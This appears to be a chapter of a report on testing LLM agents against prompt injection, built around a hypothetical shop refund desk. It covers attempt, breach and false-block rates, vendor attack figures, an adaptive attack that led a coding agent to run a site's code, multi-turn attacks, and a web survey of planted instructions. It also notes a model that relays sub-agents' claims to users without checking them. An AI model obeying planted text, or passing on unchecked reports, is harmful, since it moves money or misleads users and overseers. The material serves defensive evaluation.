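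The argument for fixed plans starts from the weakness of the alternatives. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a research paper excerpted by Conffab, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. The paper therefore proposes designs for agents that can do useful work today but are deliberately restricted in the tasks they can perform.

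AgentDojo shows why neither side can settle the question for all agents. Only 5 per cent of its workspace tasks are data dependent, so a fixed plan would limit the agent little there. In banking, where a wrong tool call can move money, the figure is 44 per cent. The benchmark's designers chose these tasks, so a company should classify its own tasks in the same way before relying on such percentages.

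An agent that investigates unfamiliar software faults can't usefully follow a complete plan written in advance, since each finding determines what to examine next. Designs like FIDES and ELBA suit it better, along with tight limits on what the agent can change. The support desk is an easier case because most letters ask for one of a few things, and an employee can deal with the others. Customers who have changed banks will wait longer for their money. If there are many such customers, the shop can add a branch to the plan that has them sign in and confirm the new account.

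## Measuring whether the protections hold

An operator can test its agent by giving it both malicious and benign content and counting the outcomes. Such a test produces three separate counts, but published results often report only one.

### Attempts, effects and blocked work

An agent *attempts* the attacker's action when it issues the tool call the attacker wants. The action *takes effect* when the call gets past every check and the money moves or the mail leaves. The cost of the protection appears in a third count, of honest tasks that the system stops:

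$$\text{attempt rate} = \frac{\text{hostile trials with the attacker's call}}{\text{all hostile trials}}, \qquad \text{breach rate} = \frac{\text{hostile trials where it took effect}}{\text{all hostile trials}}$$

$$\text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{honest tasks stopped}}{\text{all honest tasks}}$$

Suppose the shop sends 100 letters that ask for a refund to a thief's account and 200 honest ones, 20 of them from customers whose old card has closed. These invented counts compare three ways of building the desk:

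| Design | Thief's refund attempted | Thief's refund paid | Honest refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model, no gate | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 2 of 200 |
| Cheap model, gate on the destination | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Cheap model, no refunds once it has read a letter | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 200 of 200 |

A buyer who looked only at attempts would choose the careful model, which pays thieves £120 in refunds for three £40 kettles. Breaches alone wouldn't distinguish the second design from the third, which never refunds anybody. The second design's number of attempts looks alarming, but it loses no money to these letters and leaves 20 customers for an employee to phone.

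The attempt rate still matters for actions the gate can't judge. The shop has no list of permitted email texts, so an agent that readily attempts whatever a letter suggests will also send misleading emails, and no check will stop it.

Mellafe Zuvic tested a mock payment agent and measured the payments it attempted separately from those that went through. When a request was worded as a routine finance update, two low-cost models each tried to pay the attacker in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every payment. Protections can also keep an agent from completing safe tasks. In the pipeline of Safin and colleagues, no forged document led to an unsafe action, but about half the safe tasks failed.

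A tester should count effects in the payment service's records and the mail server's log, because the agent's own answer is unreliable, as the *Silent Egress* experiment showed.

### How often current models follow planted text

A published rate means little unless readers know how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives both. The table shows the results with extended thinking switched on.

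| Setting | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Software trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Software trained directly on the test cases | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

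In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser, the safeguard is "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. Anthropic gives no false-block rate with these figures, so we can't tell from them how much legitimate work the safeguards stop.

In the coding row, the attacker failed on more than 99 per cent of tries but still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios, so the success rate depends heavily on which of the two is counted. Anthropic trained this attacker on earlier models and then transferred it to Opus 5, so it had not adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive too, but describes prepared environments that already contain the attacks.

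Anthropic compared different developers' models using a fixed set of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. It built this benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers, extending a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Nobody adapted these attacks to the models under test.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 1 try | Attack succeeds within 15 tries |
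|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The cheaper GPT-5.6 variants did worse over 15 tries, at 30.4 per cent for Terra and 43.9 per cent for Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may include such safeguards, so that difference wouldn't have favoured Anthropic. But Anthropic helped build the benchmark and run the comparison, so an outside replication would carry more weight.

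Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes it only as more resistant than Opus 5. In security tests of its conduct towards users, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, so resisting instructions planted by a third party is evidently a different property from refusing a harmful user.

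OpenAI also tests jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, separately from prompt injection, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on each. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed in November 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement of "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse. The reported regressions can't be converted into a rate for planted text, and the GPT-5.6 rates above shouldn't be applied to either newer generation.

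OpenAI's scores for earlier models show why a rate needs a description of the test. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi reports that resistance on one OpenAI injection test fell from 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, so failures rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. He complains that OpenAI doesn't describe what it is measuring, and he thinks the earlier score is too high for a realistic test. VentureBeat, comparing disclosures in early 2026, found that OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 didn't separate the settings in which an agent works or show the effect of repeated tries. Google had published only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

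### Cheap models and expensive ones

Shops that answer thousands of letters a day probably use cheap models for at least some of the work. In a separate test of 27 models, summarised in his audit of agent frameworks, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. The 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

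These are attempt rates from a closed test environment that no real data could leave. The source gives no paired confidence interval for the difference between the groups, so the ratio of about 3.2 describes these 27 models and may not hold for others. The groups also overlap, since some flagships had high rates. Among the models he lists, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. He assigned models to the low-cost group by their price and suitability for heavy traffic, without knowing which models companies deploy.

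Wording made a large difference too. In a separate set of paired tests, he compared a crude command with the same request presented as part of the task:

| Model | Crude command | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

Gemma would have scored perfectly on a test that used only crude commands. One author wrote all the attacks, which arrived by one route and allowed a single turn, so the rates are better evidence of how wording affects success than of how often real attacks would succeed.

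### Whether a well-trained model can be trusted by identity

If training made models nearly immune to planted text, a builder might let one agent act on another's message because a well-trained model sent it. The best evidence that training could achieve this is how fast attack success rates are falling. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate fell from 31.5 to 3.7 per cent in the browser test without any safeguards, and from 7.03 to 0.56 per cent in the coding test. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the zero success rate in the browser test depends on auto mode, and that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

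However, progress has been uneven across models. In the same browser test, attacks succeeded in 29.7 per cent of tries against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards and 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5, so a builder can't infer a model's resistance from its developer or general ability.

The standard reply to the optimistic case concerns repetition. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

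$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which for $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ is about 63 per cent. A thief can send a hundred letters in an afternoon.

Real tries are not independent, and measured rates rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one try, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. (The last figure matches the textbook example by coincidence.) Applying the formula to each model's rate on a single try gives:

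| Model | Rate on one try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If scenario $i$ has its own rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ scenarios, then

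$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

because extra tries are wasted on scenarios that have already fallen and on those that never will. An attacker who learns from each failure pushes the other way. The formula is therefore a warning about the direction of the risk, and a builder who wants the size has to measure it with many tries.

If 1 per cent of attacks succeed, a hundred hostile letters produce one success on average, and a planted web page that 10,000 agents read produces about a hundred, whether or not the attempts are independent. Anthropic points out that a single page can reach any agent that opens it. It also argues that its tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. That is a fair defence of the tests, but a shop that answers anyone who writes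 gives its attackers plenty of feedback.

Even an injection rate of zero would not justify trusting a message by its sender, since the thief's letter contains no planted command. A more direct reason for doubt is that Opus 5 may relay its sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic had another model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the alignment assessment in its card against internal records, and the review noted preliminary measurements suggesting this behaviour. Anthropic judged the review broadly reasonable and plans to examine settings with several agents. The injection rates above do not measure whether an orchestrator verifies such claims, and one that doesn't would pass on a misled agent's report no matter how well it resisted planted commands itself.

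Training is still useful because it reduces how often the other defences are needed, and it is the main protection for outputs that no fixed rule can check, such as the wording of a reply.

### What adaptive attackers have found

*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence could defeat most of the published defences it tested. Later results are better for the strongest products but don't overturn this finding.

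The clearest recent case is Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check and became the default in August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this target that succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, on a small sample.

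Rehberger arranged a website so that the ordinary steps an agent takes to summarise a page would end with it running his code. The agent even declined to run an unfamiliar program along the way. A test that checks whether a model obeys planted commands would have missed this attack, because the page did not tell the agent to do anything harmful.

Conversations give attackers another way to adapt. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models from five vendors. The attacks came through the conversation itself, not through a document the agent opened, so the rates don't carry over to the support desk. The comparison between single messages and longer exchanges is still informative:

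| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking of models changed between the two kinds of test, so a buyer who relied on the first could pick a model that does poorly on the second. A support desk that exchanges several messages with a customer should include such exchanges in its own tests, with the attacker reading each reply before writing the next message.

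A builder can also test the defences around the model without first finding an attack that fools it. Mellafe Zuvic sent his gate a fixed harmful call, and Zhou and colleagues gave their reading agent the attacker's instruction as its real task. Both tests assume that the model has already failed, so a more persuasive attack wouldn't make their results obsolete.

### What zero failures prove

A test with no failures leaves room for a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

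$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Applied to results already mentioned, this gives:

| Result | What it counts | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Harmless calls that ScopeGate denied | 26% |
| 0 of 29 | Unauthorised calls from an adapting model that ScopeGate allowed | 10% |
| 0 of 48 | Prepared attacks that ScopeGate allowed | 6% |
| 0 of 129 | Browser scenarios broken with auto mode on | 2.3% |

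It takes 299 trials without a failure to bring the limit below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1 per cent. The evidence that ScopeGate does not block legitimate work is the weakest in the table, although a false-block rate near 26 per cent would make a support desk unworkable.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. ScopeGate's 48 prepared attacks meet neither condition. Mellafe Zuvic chose them to probe particular weaknesses, such as disguised spellings of an account name, values of the wrong type and missing replay keys. They are closer to a checklist than to a random sample of real attacks, and another 48 variations on the same tricks would add little. The 29 calls came from a model that learned why each earlier call had failed, so they depended on one another. Mellafe Zuvic describes both zeros as bounded by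 the attacks and the budget he used.

The commissioned test of Claude Code shows how misleading such a limit can be. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.4 per cent on the attack success rate. The runs were not independent, though, because each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to 4.1 per cent. Rehberger's success rate was far above both limits because his attack was of a kind that the scenarios did not represent, and more runs of the same scenarios would not have revealed it.

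### Injection attempts outside the laboratory

To find out what attackers are doing, rather than what laboratory tests show they could do, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It published the results in April 2026. Software first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by intent, and people reviewed what remained. The filtering was necessary because most of the initial matches were articles and research about prompt injection.

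Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries, and others tried to have their business recommended over competitors. Many pages contained instructions for AI agents not to crawl them, and one contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete users' files. It considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

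The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives this as a relative increase, so the group may still be small. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* goes further, concluding that the threat is no longer confined to research. That is fair for attempts to influence what assistants recommend, but Google's examples of theft and destruction looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners.

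The study is likely to underestimate the problem for a support desk because the archive leaves out most social media, anything behind a login and all private mail. A search for known phrases would also miss both Rehberger's page and the thief's letter, which contain none. The academic paper *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies how common such pages are, what techniques they use and what they are meant to achieve. The shop would learn more about its own risk from its refund records, by checking how many letters ask for money to go to a new account and how many of those later prove false.

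### An acceptance checklist

The shop should set its limits before testing and accept the desk only if it observes each of these results:

1. A tester puts a unique harmless phrase in a customer's letter. A search of every agent's input, stored notes and outgoing mail finds it only where the map of text paths allows.
2. A script, with no model involved, asks the refund tool to pay an account that did not pay for the order. The payment service's log shows no payment.
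3. A tester disconnects the order database and repeats an ordinary refund request. The gate denies it.
4. After all the hostile letters have run, the gate's policy and the customers' payment details are identical to copies made beforehand.
5. An outside tester who knows the design gets a stated number of tries, reads the desk's replies and adapts. The payment and mail logs show no action the tester was not entitled to cause, and the report gives attempts and effects separately, by try and by scenario.
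6. The desk processes a month of real, honest letters. The share of legitimate refunds it stops, and the share it sends to an employee, both stay below the limits.
7. An employee approves an exceptional refund, and a tester then changes one digit of the account number. The payment does not go through until the employee approves the new call.
8. The shop changes a model, a tool or a standing instruction. A new dated set of results for items 1 to 7 exists before the changed desk handles real letters.
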